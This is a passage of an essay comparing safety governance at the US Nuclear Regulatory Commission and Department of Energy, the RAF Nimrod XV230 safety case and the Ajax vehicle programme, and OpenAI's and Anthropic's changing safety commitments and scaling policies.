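Trump made Wright chairman in January 2025, according to World Nuclear News' *US NRC adds 'enabling' focus to mission statement*. He dismissed Hanson from the commission that June. The dismissal may have affected the NRC more than any wording of its mission, because it showed the remaining commissioners that they could lose their jobs too. By June 2026 Ho Nieh was chairman. *'Independence does not mean isolation'* (Acharya, 2026) reported that Nieh defended the agency's autonomy while arguing that rising electricity demand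 required faster licensing.

The NRC's workforce of somewhat under 3,000 shrank by about 500 between July 2024 and June 2026. GAO's *Nuclear Power*, published in September 2026, found that most of the losses were voluntary retirements. In the ADVANCE Act, Congress had given the NRC new powers to hire people directly and pay them more. By July 2026 the agency had used neither, and had awarded performance bonuses to only 18 people. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC staff* shows that a federal hiring freeze was already in force when the commissioners discussed the new mission with staff in early 2025. During a government shutdown that autumn, the NRC announced that it had ceased normal operations but would continue essential work on Trump's order.

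### Three reactors by 4 July 2026

On the day he signed the NRC order, Trump also told the Department of Energy to start approving experimental reactors itself. The department has long regulated its own research and weapons reactors, and a company building a reactor under contract with it does not need an NRC licence, as Power Magazine explained. In the order, *Reforming Nuclear Reactor Testing at the Department of Energy* (White House, 2025), Trump wrote that the energy secretary "shall approve at least three reactors" outside the national laboratories. The goal was for each to reach criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by 4 July 2026, the country's 250th birthday.

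Trump had thus decided how many reactors would pass before anyone had applied. There was still some room for honest review, because the department chose 11 projects in August 2025, according to GAIN's *U.S. Department of Energy Reactor Pilot Program*, and could have rejected eight of them and still met his target. But the programme also reunited promotion and regulation in the department that had inherited the AEC's promotional work. Each company had a "Concierge Team" that worked to speed up its application and reported directly to the energy secretary.

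Four reactors went critical by the deadline.

| Date in 2026 | Reactor | Developer | Site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 June | Mark-0 | Antares Nuclear | Idaho National Laboratory |
| 18 June | Ward 250 | Valar Atomics | San Rafael Energy Lab, Utah |
| 30 June | Unity | Deployable Energy | Idaho National Laboratory |
| 4 July | Aalo-X | Aalo Atomics | Idaho National Laboratory |

The Department of Energy (2026) announced that it had exceeded the president's goal. Aalo's president said the company had gone from breaking ground to a chain reaction in eight months, whereas research reactors usually take at least two years to build. However, the order had required all three reactors to be outside national laboratories, and only Ward 250 was. The department had also approved Unity under a successor to the pilot programme.

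Power Magazine noted that all four were zero-power tests, in which a reactor produces essentially no measurable energy. The main danger in a meltdown, as at Fukushima, is the heat that radioactive material in the fuel gives off after shutdown. A reactor at zero power creates hardly any of this material, so the tests provided almost no evidence about the risk of an accident at full power. Yet the Department of Energy said the first test "confirms that the reactor can operate safely". Acharya and Tamborrino (2026), in *Trump DOE hits its target on small nuclear reactors*, wrote that the hard part was still to come.

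These reactors are also small. A commercial version of Ward 250 would generate five megawatts of electricity (ExchangeMonitor, 2026), about half a per cent of a large plant's output, so its worst accident would probably be much smaller. But the department's decisions could affect later commercial plants, because Trump told the NRC to create a faster approval route for designs the department had tested, and not to revisit risks the department had already addressed.

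### The rewritten safety rules

To meet the deadline, the Department of Energy rewrote its internal safety orders and shared them with the companies but not the public. For *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules*, Brumfiel (2026) obtained more than a dozen of the new orders and found that over 750 pages had been cut, leaving them about a third of their original length. Shorter rules are not necessarily weaker, but several of the changes reduced what companies had to do.

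The department removed the requirement to keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), which could allow thinner shielding and longer shifts. It no longer required a designated engineer for each critical safety system, although Admiral Rickover had considered this kind of personal responsibility essential. It replaced a ban on most radioactive discharges into public sewers with a statement that companies "should" avoid them. It also cut seven security directives, totalling more than 500 pages, to a single 23-page directive. Finally, it raised the radiation dose to a worker that would trigger an accident investigation, so fewer small accidents may be investigated, even though they provide an early test of a risk estimate.

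Lyman accused the department of "taking a wrecking ball" to a system that had prevented another Three Mile Island. Kathryn Huff, who had run the department's nuclear energy office under Biden, agreed that ALARA was worth reconsidering because operators had often applied it too strictly, but she wanted a public discussion before the department loosened its rules. Emily Caffrey, a health physicist, did not think ALARA had been a serious problem for the industry. Hanson doubted that the cuts would speed up reviews, because the detailed rules had told contractors how to comply.

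The department said it was committed to the highest standards of safety. It published the new orders in February 2026, after the broadcaster NPR filed a freedom-of-information request (Michigan Public, 2026).

### Whether the wording mattered

The best-documented cuts to safety rules came from the Department of Energy, whose mission the ADVANCE Act had not changed. A presidential deadline was apparently enough to prompt them. This shows that a regulator can loosen its rules quickly without a change to the wording of its mission. It does not show that an agency's purpose is unimportant, because the department had been responsible for promoting nuclear power since its creation.

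The effect at the NRC is harder to isolate. Only four months passed between the new mission statement and Trump's order, and in that time the agency also had a new president, a new chairman and a hiring freeze. On 2 May 2025, staff issued *Mission Statement Implementation Guidance* (Gavrilas, 2025), which called the statement "an opportunity to reshape the way the NRC operates". Senior staff evidently took the new wording seriously, but the guidance shows only what they planned, not what reviewers did.

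The clearest effect of section 501 was to let Trump present a disputed change in the NRC's role as something Congress had already required, with support from both parties. He would probably have issued the executive order anyway, since the rest of it follows his wider energy policy.

Faster reviews would not settle the question either, because deadlines would shorten them whatever the mission statement said, and new software might too. Graham (2026), in *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*, reported that the NRC credited AI tools with some of the time saved.

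Accidents are too rare to show whether the risk has changed. If the yearly risk of a meltdown at each of the country's 94 operating reactors rose tenfold, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, there would still be a 62 per cent chance of no meltdown in five years. Inspection findings and workers' radiation doses would show a change sooner, but the NRC has revised its inspection system and proposed new rules for monitoring and reporting doses. The number of recorded problems might therefore fall without reactors becoming any safer.

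Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, senior Democrats on the committees that fund the NRC, asked for better evidence in a letter that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published in September. They counted 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents under revision. Their requests included ten years of dose records as a baseline and every formal dissent by NRC staff, with the managers' replies. The dissents could be the most useful for judging the mission statement. Its wording mattered if managers overruled safety concerns by citing the duty to enable nuclear power, but probably not if they cited a deadline or a shortage of reviewers.

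Comparing the NRC with the states might also help. Most states license medical and industrial radioactive materials themselves, under agreements with the NRC, and they did not adopt its new mission. If the NRC became more lenient than the states between January and May 2025, the mission's wording and the new chairman would both be possible causes.

In 1998 Congress also told the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to restate its mission with more emphasis on serving taxpayers. The IRS then seized far less property from people who owed money, but the same law had threatened its employees with dismissal for mistreating taxpayers, so the effect of the new mission can't be isolated in that case either. The NRC may eventually provide a cleaner test. A later president could revoke Trump's order and restore the lost staff, while section 501 would stay in force unless Congress repealed it. If reviewers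 then went back to asking for as much evidence as they did before 2025, the new mission statement would probably have made little difference.

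## The Nimrod crash and signed acceptance of risk

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Some researchers now want AI companies to write safety cases. Britain's Ministry of Defence (MOD) made them compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002, and by March 2005 it had one for the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force (RAF) reconnaissance aircraft. Eighteen months later, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The safety case had listed the fire hazard, and the MOD had graded it "Tolerable".

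### The fire

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 had just refuelled in mid-air over Helmand Province when alarms warned the crew of fire and smoke in two bays. The pilots turned towards Kandahar airfield, but six minutes after the first alarm the aircraft exploded at about 3,000 feet. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who later became a judge, led the official review of the accident from 2007 to 2009. He explained in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013) that the crew had no chance of controlling the fire, because it was in a part of the fuselage that they could not reach and that had no automatic extinguishers.

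XV230 had entered service in 1969, and its makers had put fuel close to sources of heat in three stages. The first was the cross-feed duct, a pipe that carried hot air from one engine to another so that the crew could shut engines down and restart them in flight. According to the engineering society SPE, the duct ran close to fuel pipes, through the bottom of a bay next to a fuel tank. The hot-air pipes could reach 400 degrees. In about 1979 British Aerospace added a cooling system that drew on the same hot air, and in about 1989 it fitted permanent equipment for refuelling in flight.

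Enemy forces near the crash site cut short the examination of the wreckage, most of which later disappeared. An RAF board of inquiry worked from photographs and recovered recordings, and British and American safety agencies confirmed its main conclusions. Haddon-Cave had no doubt that the hot pipework ignited the fuel. He was less certain where the fuel came from, but thought it had most likely overflowed during refuelling.

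Fuel leaks on Nimrods in the 1970s and 1980s were a warning, but they caused little alarm, which Haddon-Cave later called normalization of deviance. There was a further warning in November 2004, when a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod before the safety case was finished.

### Writing the safety case

The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to Pennington in *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems, the successor to the aircraft's manufacturers, identified and assessed the hazards in the first two phases. The MOD's Nimrod project team, which managed support for the fleet, carried out the third phase. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

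A safety case depends on a hazard log, a list of what could go wrong. The Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log* requires someone to either recommend further action on each entry or formally accept the risk and record why. According to *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the official summary of Haddon-Cave's review, BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the Nimrod's hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". Many of these entries had only a vague recommendation for more work. Hazard 73, a fire caused by the cross-feed duct, was both open and unclassified.

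The project team then graded the outstanding hazards itself and rated Hazard 73 "Tolerable". The grade depended on probability as well as severity, so the team could tolerate a hazard that would destroy an aircraft if it thought the event unlikely enough. George Baber, who led the team, told the inquest that it had graded an explosion in the bay as "improbable". Army Technology reports that he thought the explosion should have been graded higher, which would have led to further action.

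Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He attributed this partly to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. By the rule of three, 30 years without a fire of this kind are consistent with an annual chance of up to 10 per cent of one somewhere in the fleet. The record was also less relevant than it looked because the permanent refuelling equipment was only about 15 years old and the RAF had begun flying the aircraft much harder in the late 1990s.

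The assumption affected how people prepared the safety case. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* describes the review's complaint that this was an "archaeological" exercise, in which people searched old design papers for evidence that the aircraft was safe when they should have looked for reasons why it might not be. According to Haddon-Cave's *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), the crews and engineers who worked on Nimrods at RAF Kinloss had no part in the safety case, and very few knew that it existed.

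### How three organisations signed it off

BAE Systems handed over its work at meetings in 2004, where it gave the impression that the task was complete. Haddon-Cave found that the company "deliberately did not disclose" how many hazards it had left open. The project team, which had put a relatively junior person in charge of the safety case, signed off the work without reading the company's reports carefully. QinetiQ also signed it off, although it had read none of the reports and had sent someone poorly briefed to the critical meeting.

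On paper, three organisations had checked the safety case. If three independent readers each had a one in five chance of missing a serious gap, all three would miss it only once in 125 times. But a reviewer who signs without opening the report does nothing to reduce the chance of a miss. The extra signatures may even have made matters worse, by giving each organisation a reason to assume that another had read the report.

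Nearly everyone involved appears to have sincerely believed that the aircraft was safe, but on Haddon-Cave's account, BAE Systems deliberately concealed that it had not finished the analysis. People who saw the remaining work as a formality would have thought it harmless to hide that it was unfinished.

Similar faults existed outside the armed forces. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash heard a railway inspector say that using outside consultants to write safety cases was "completely ineffective". Another witness said that auditors checked paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Cullen began publishing his findings in 2001, the year BAE Systems started work on the Nimrod safety case.

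### Budget cuts and an earlier warning

In July 1998 an RAF review team warned that the Nimrod force had too few people and too few serviceable aircraft for its workload. It called for managers who were "highly attentive" to the threat to safety. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of Haddon-Cave's report, quotes the notes of a meeting two months later that dismissed the warning as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". As at NASA in 1986, the people closest to the hardware had to prove their concern before anyone would take it seriously.

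A government defence review published the same year led to deep cuts and repeated reorganisation. The part of the MOD that supported aircraft in service had to reduce its costs by 20 per cent in about five years. The ministry abolished the post of chief engineer of the RAF and removed a level of senior officers from the chain of responsibility for airworthiness. Meanwhile the Nimrod's replacement was late, so the old aircraft had to keep flying. A former senior RAF officer told Haddon-Cave that by 2004 "you had to be on top of your budget" to get ahead.

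The officer was speaking after the accident, but the savings targets and the abolished posts are documented. They explain why a manager might have neglected the safety case, but not why BAE Systems misled its customer. The cuts affected the whole of defence, so if they were an important cause, other safety cases of the period should have been poor too. Haddon-Cave did find the same shortcomings in military safety cases generally.

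### The replies to the review

Haddon-Cave published *The Nimrod Review* on 28 October 2009. It attributed a major part of the accident to organisational causes but also criticised ten people, most by name: three each from BAE Systems and the project team, two from QinetiQ and two former heads of defence logistics. Haddon-Cave had no statutory powers and worked on MOD premises with some staff on loan from the ministry, but Pennington thought the report's conclusions left no doubt about its independence.

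In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures and apologised "unreservedly". That is much less than admitting that staff had deliberately withheld information. Two weeks later the company's chairman, Dick Olver, dismissed the review's conclusions at a public meeting, according to CAAT's *BAE Chairman dismisses Nimrod Review conclusions* (2009). CAAT campaigns against the arms trade, so it is not a neutral source.

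Baber argued in his defence that the ministry had given him too much to do and too little support. He told Haddon-Cave that he had at times faced a "lack of supervision" and felt "abandoned" when the level of officers above him disappeared. He had to deliver savings, support aircraft in two wars and keep an ageing fleet in service, a job described as "awesome". At the inquest he also pointed to the underlying design flaw, which predated work on the safety case.

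Haddon-Cave accepted that these pressures partly explained the failures of Baber and a colleague but did not think they excused them. This seems fair. An equally able manager in the same post might well have neglected the safety case, so the neglect had an organisational cause, but no one in the post was obliged to sign for work they had not read properly. He also defended the MOD against the coroner's remark that it had a "cavalier approach to safety", arguing that the problems lay in structure, culture and procedure rather than indifference.

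### Duty holders

The Nimrod's safety case shows that a required document can hide a risk as well as expose it. The fatal hazard was listed and numbered, but people took the list as a sign that someone had dealt with it. Someone with the power to reject such a document must also have a reason to read it. In the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which also relies on documents for certification, any of three offices can halt the process. Each of the Nimrod's signatories could have refused to sign, but refusing would have caused delay and expense, and signing appeared to have no drawbacks.

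Haddon-Cave proposed a new system of airworthiness regulation to change this, and in December 2009 the government told Parliament how it would carry out his recommendations (UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009)). The system that followed centres on duty holders, named officers who are personally accountable for the risk to life from particular aircraft. Duty holders are appointed at three levels, typically a station commander, a more senior commander and the head of the service.

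A duty holder has to judge that each risk is both tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. A tolerable risk is below an upper limit that applies however useful the flying is. British regulators have generally treated a 1 in 1,000 chance of death each year as the most that any worker should face. A risk is ALARP when any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. A duty holder who can't make a risk meet both conditions must pass it up to the next level or stop the flying.

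To illustrate the second test with invented figures, suppose a fleet with five years left in service has a 1 in 100 chance each year of losing an aircraft with 14 people on board, or 0.7 expected deaths in total. If the ministry values preventing a death at £2 million, and multiplies by five because it can reject a safety measure only when the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, it should be willing to spend up to £7 million on removing the hazard. If someone recorded the annual risk as 1 in 100,000, the limit falls to £7,000, and almost any modification looks unreasonable. The ALARP test therefore offers no protection against an underestimate. Accountability may help, because it gives the officer a personal reason to ask where the figure came from.

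The Military Aviation Authority (MAA), which opened in 2010, writes the rules and checks that duty holders and contractors follow them. It is independent of the commanders who fly the aircraft and the teams that buy and support them, but still part of the Ministry of Defence. Under its rules, a project team can no longer be the final judge of its own safety case.

Haddon-Cave also wanted to rename safety cases "Risk Cases", so that nobody would begin by assuming safety, and to have the services write them with help from front-line crews. The ministry kept the old name. But the Military Aviation Authority's manual on safety cases, *MASSC Issue 3*, devotes a chapter to common pitfalls, including those of the Nimrod. Other official guidance, *AAPWG Paper 011*, covers hazards that arise from where parts sit in relation to one another, and advises that an aircraft that has been modified or in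 service for some time will probably need the whole airframe analysed for them. Such an analysis of the Nimrod would have had a good chance of identifying hot pipes beside fuel pipes.

### The record since 2010

In 2013 Haddon-Cave said the MAA was well on the way to becoming "a world-class organization". His praise is weak evidence, because he had recommended creating the MAA and it was only three years old.

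A later accident shows some of the system's limits. On 17 November 2021 an RAF F-35B fighter crashed into the Mediterranean while taking off from the carrier *Queen Elizabeth*, because one of its protective covers was still in the engine intake. The pilot ejected and survived. Aerossurance's *The Loss of RAF F-35B ZM152* (2023), a consultancy's summary of the official inquiry, treats the crash as an organisational accident and argues that asking only who left the cover in place "misses the real reasons". Duty holders did not prevent the crash, though no system prevents every accident. The Defence Safety Authority, which includes the MAA, ran the inquiry, so the same organisation regulates military flying and investigates its failures.

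Major accidents are so rare that a better test of the system than counting them is whether bad news now reaches people who can act on it. The MOD extended duty holding beyond aviation, and its clearest recent failure to pass a warning upward involved a vehicle.

### Ajax

Ajax is a family of armoured vehicles that General Dynamics builds in south Wales for the British Army, which has ordered 589. Its faults have made soldiers ill but have not caused a catastrophe. But the programme, like the Nimrod's safety case, depended on people reporting risks accurately to those who had to accept them.

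The first public warning about the Ajax vehicle came in December 2021, when a Ministry of Defence review found failings in how the ministry had handled health and safety concerns during trials. The review also found wider problems in how the ministry buys equipment, which led to a second review by the barrister Clive Sheldon, published in June 2023 (Ministry of Defence, *The Ajax Lessons Learned Review*, 2023). In 2025 the ministry nevertheless declared that Ajax had reached initial operating capability, the stage at which a squadron can deploy.

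That November, 35 soldiers reported symptoms from noise and vibration during an exercise called Titan Storm. Luke Pollard, the minister responsible, stopped the use of Ajax in training and, in December, in trials. *‘Angry is an understatement’* (Markson, 2026) reports that in January 2026 he withdrew the declaration of operating capability and the official in charge of the programme lost the post. A review had found that safety issues "were not elevated to an appropriate level". Pollard said that briefings to ministers "did not reflect the full breadth" of the risks.

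Army investigators found no single cause for the soldiers' symptoms. Pollard (2026) told Parliament in April that they had identified a combination of factors. Grading each entry in a hazard log separately works badly in such cases, because several hazards that are tolerable individually may be intolerable together.

A further review, led by the engineer Jonathan Simcock, was published on 30 November 2026. Simcock concluded that the ministry had declared Ajax ready too early and had failed seriously in quality, safety, assurance and listening to soldiers. Fox and Lion's *UK adds £2.2bn to Ajax budget after safety review* (2026) reports that he found no evidence that leaders had knowingly concealed safety concerns from ministers, and that he cited optimism bias and poor communication instead. Lieutenant General Zac Stenning, who commands the Army's land forces, accepted that "we did not listen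 well enough". The same day, the ministry added £2.2 billion to the budget, bringing the total to £8.5 billion (Lynch, *Troubled Ajax army vehicle programme had serious safety failures, review finds*, 2026).

If Simcock is right, Ajax resembles structural secrecy more than a cover-up. Pollard had the power to reject the vehicle and used it within weeks, but only after soldiers had fallen ill. The power to reject a risk is of little use to someone who receives an incomplete account of it, and personal accountability may discourage subordinates from reporting bad news if they expect to be blamed. Limited training has since resumed. General Dynamics now reports to Pollard's office every 30 days on its efforts to improve quality, which gives him a source outside the Army, although that source is the vehicle's manufacturer.

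## The stated missions of AI companies and their safety practice

OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, wrote safety into their founding purposes. Their leaders have publicly warned that AI could wipe out humanity, unlike NASA's managers, who quoted a tiny risk before *Challenger*. But leaders can also underestimate a risk by acting as if it were small. Both companies have rewritten their safety commitments while competing with each other, so their promises can be compared with their actions.

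### OpenAI's wording, 2015 to 2026

A group including Sam Altman and Elon Musk founded OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory in December 2015. They announced that it would develop AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

In its 2018 Charter, which was still on its website in June 2026, OpenAI said its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI worried that the last stage of development might become a race with no time for safety. It promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and to start assisting that project. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two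 years".

OpenAI is one of the few companies that have promised to give way to a competitor, but it alone would judge whether a rival was close enough to building AGI and careful enough. People who join a company because they think it is more careful than its rivals are unlikely to decide that a rival is careful enough.

In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary to pay for computing power and capped the returns its investors could earn. OpenAI's February 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and beyond* presents the cap and the Charter's promise as protections against bad incentives. Without a cap, according to the statement, the company might "risk deploying something potentially catastrophically dangerous" in pursuit of profit.

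OpenAI removed the cap on investors' returns in October 2025, when it turned its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. It had argued that investors would not otherwise provide the money it needed. The non-profit kept about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint the directors. Delaware's attorney general did not object to the change after OpenAI agreed that the directors would consider only the mission, and not shareholders' returns, in decisions about safety and security.

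The next month OpenAI released its 2024 tax return, which cut its mission to one sentence. Ebrahim, in *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders*, noted that the previous version had described AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and linked the change to the company's turn towards profit. Willison (2026) compared the filings since 2016 and found that OpenAI did not add the word "safely" until its 2022 filing, although earlier versions had mentioned safe AI in other ways. This contradicts Fortune (2026), which reported that the word had appeared in every earlier filing.

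The new mission statement in OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* is almost identical to the one in the 2018 Charter, which also omitted "safely". The omission is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI had changed its mind about safety. The removal of the phrase about financial return is more significant, because OpenAI now had investors who expected a return.

*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April, set out five new principles and did not repeat the promise to stop and assist a rival. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside, though Altman did not say whether the principles replaced the Charter. He expected "periods" in which OpenAI would need to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. He also promised to explain when, how and why the principles changed.

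Altman did not explain the missing promise, but he had given a possible reason on his personal blog that month. He compared AGI to a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things", and proposed sharing the technology so widely that nobody held the ring. On this view, helping one rival to reach AGI first would increase the danger. This is a coherent reason to drop the promise, but the promise named a condition under which OpenAI would stop competing, and Altman replaced it with an expectation that nobody could hold the company to.

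### What OpenAI did in those years

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, to use over four years. The promise did not cover later purchases, so the team's share would have shrunk as OpenAI added computing power. If the total had tripled every year, for example, the promised amount would have been less than 1 per cent of it after three years.

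Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". According to news reports that month, people who knew the team's work said it had never received the promised share of compute. Another OpenAI researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left in April after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached AGI.

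OpenAI said it was spreading safety work across its research groups. Admiral Bowman ran the Navy's reactor programme on a similar principle, so closing a separate safety team does not prove neglect. OpenAI's failure to provide the computing power it had promised is stronger evidence, because it had promised a specific amount. The wording of its Charter had not changed and still committed the company to "the research required to make AGI safe".

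OpenAI's non-profit board discovered in November 2023 how little power it had. It dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with the directors. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. Within five days Altman was back, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him lost their seats.

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to measure and limit severe risks. The revision said OpenAI might relax its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to remain more protective than the rival. In 2018, it had committed to stop competing if a careful rival made enough progress. The 2025 policy has some logic, since withholding a dangerous capability protects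 few people if it is available elsewhere, but it lets the least careful developer influence everyone else's standards.

### Anthropic's trust and its duty to the public

Former OpenAI employees, including Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, founded Anthropic in 2021 as a public benefit corporation. Axios's *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) explains that the company must weigh what its shareholders want against a duty to develop advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term good. Axios thought some investors might value the shares less as a result. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the duty, so the wider public it is meant to benefit has no right to sue.

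Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares and can elect a majority of the board. Anthropic describes the trust as "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". But when the company announced the trust in 2023, it disclosed that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trustees' powers without their consent.

The trustees have less influence over individual safety decisions. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in February 2026, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, then send it to the board and the trust. The assessment needs approval from both bodies only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks rivals already pose. In April, Anthropic gave the trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

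### Successive versions of the scaling policy

Anthropic's scaling policy, first published in September 2023, was meant to make safeguards stricter as models became more dangerous, for instance once a model could help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

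The company's own record of changes, kept by Anthropic (2026), shows a mixture of tightening and loosening.

| Version | Main change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Replaced fixed tests with a written case that a model is below the danger threshold; full assessments every six months instead of three | Wider evidence, less often |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes | Stricter |
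| 2.2, May 2025 | Stopped requiring security against sophisticated insiders at the level then coming into force | Looser |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Dropped the unconditional promise to pause; added public goals and regular risk reports | Looser on stopping, stricter on reporting |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Gave the trust a role in outside reviews | Stricter |

In its explanation of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) argued that if a careful company paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. It also could not tell from its tests how dangerous a model was, because its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high. Governments had begun to prioritise competitiveness, and no company could put some of the strongest safeguards in place alone. Anthropic cited a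 RAND report that called security against the most capable states "currently not possible". It could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose.

Anthropic also claimed some successes. It said the need to comply had pushed it to build better filters against questions about chemical and biological weapons, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar policies within months. If so, a written commitment changed what people built. But Anthropic called the cost of these safeguards reasonable, so they did not test whether it would keep an expensive promise.

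The new policy still includes promises to delay. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will wait until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its close competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. It has not promised to delay if it is in a close race with a careless rival, where the pressure to cut corners would be greatest. Anthropic later clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

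Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, called version 3.0 the most significant update yet to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The employee who led the rewrite defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The employee said Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if rivals did not make similar ones, but accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the post replied that the old policy had read as unconditional and that Anthropic's staff had never described it otherwise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concluded that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments", but thought it better to admit this than to break them silently.

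Barkett and colleagues' test for telling learning from drift gives mixed results here. Anthropic based version 2.0 largely on a year of running its own tests, which looks like learning. It narrowed the security standard in May 2025, the month it first had to meet it, which looks more like adjusting a rule to fit what the company could do. It cited both uncertain science and rivals' behaviour as reasons for version 3.0.

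Anthropic's public goals are not binding, but it has met some of them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that by October the company had built an automated system for finding ways around its weapons filters, almost three months ahead of schedule. Anthropic set this goal and judged the result itself.

### Leaders who signed and kept building

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, from May 2023, says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis signed it. They gave no probability and promised no action, and their three companies went on building more powerful models. In September 2025, Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent.

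Leaders who believe this and still build may be gambling, but they argue that building lowers the risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the comparison with rolling dice, arguing that the size of the risk depends on how carefully people build. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because it might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and would delay great benefits. A careful company can also start what Amodei calls a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers.

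The argument works for one company but becomes doubtful when several use it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if a careful company takes part and 12 per cent if it leaves the field to others. Taking part is then safer. But suppose also that five companies reason this way, and that the chance would be 3 per cent if they all slowed down together. Their separate decisions then more than triple the risk. Nor can every company be more careful than the rest. A commenter on *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, a forum post about AI companies, thought the reasoning sensible for a company that would use its power well, but found it worrying that people at so many companies believed this of their own.

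Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Compton's condition for building the atomic bomb was stricter, because he wanted to be convinced of safety before going on.

In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on safety could keep up. Leaders of some other large AI companies backed the call, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026). Anthropic took its own first steps on 30 November. For 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art, it will not use that model in research to make future models more capable. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and that Amodei's proposed law would require a wait of 60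 to 90 days.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. Even if AI systems needed six more generations to improve themselves to a critical level, as Häggström assumed for the sake of argument, the waits would add only 12 weeks in total. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserted without argument that AI would turn out well if everyone did their jobs. The measures are at least more than words, since a six-week delay sets a company back in a close race. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading that day, so investors do not seem to have expected the measures to cost the company much.

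### Four mechanisms and the evidence for them

In September 2026, Barkett and colleagues argued that AI companies show the conditions that led to normalization of deviance at NASA. They pointed out that NASA and Boeing at least had mature procedures when their standards drifted, while no leading AI laboratory is much more than a decade old. They named four mechanisms: production pressure, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy and the erosion of independent oversight.

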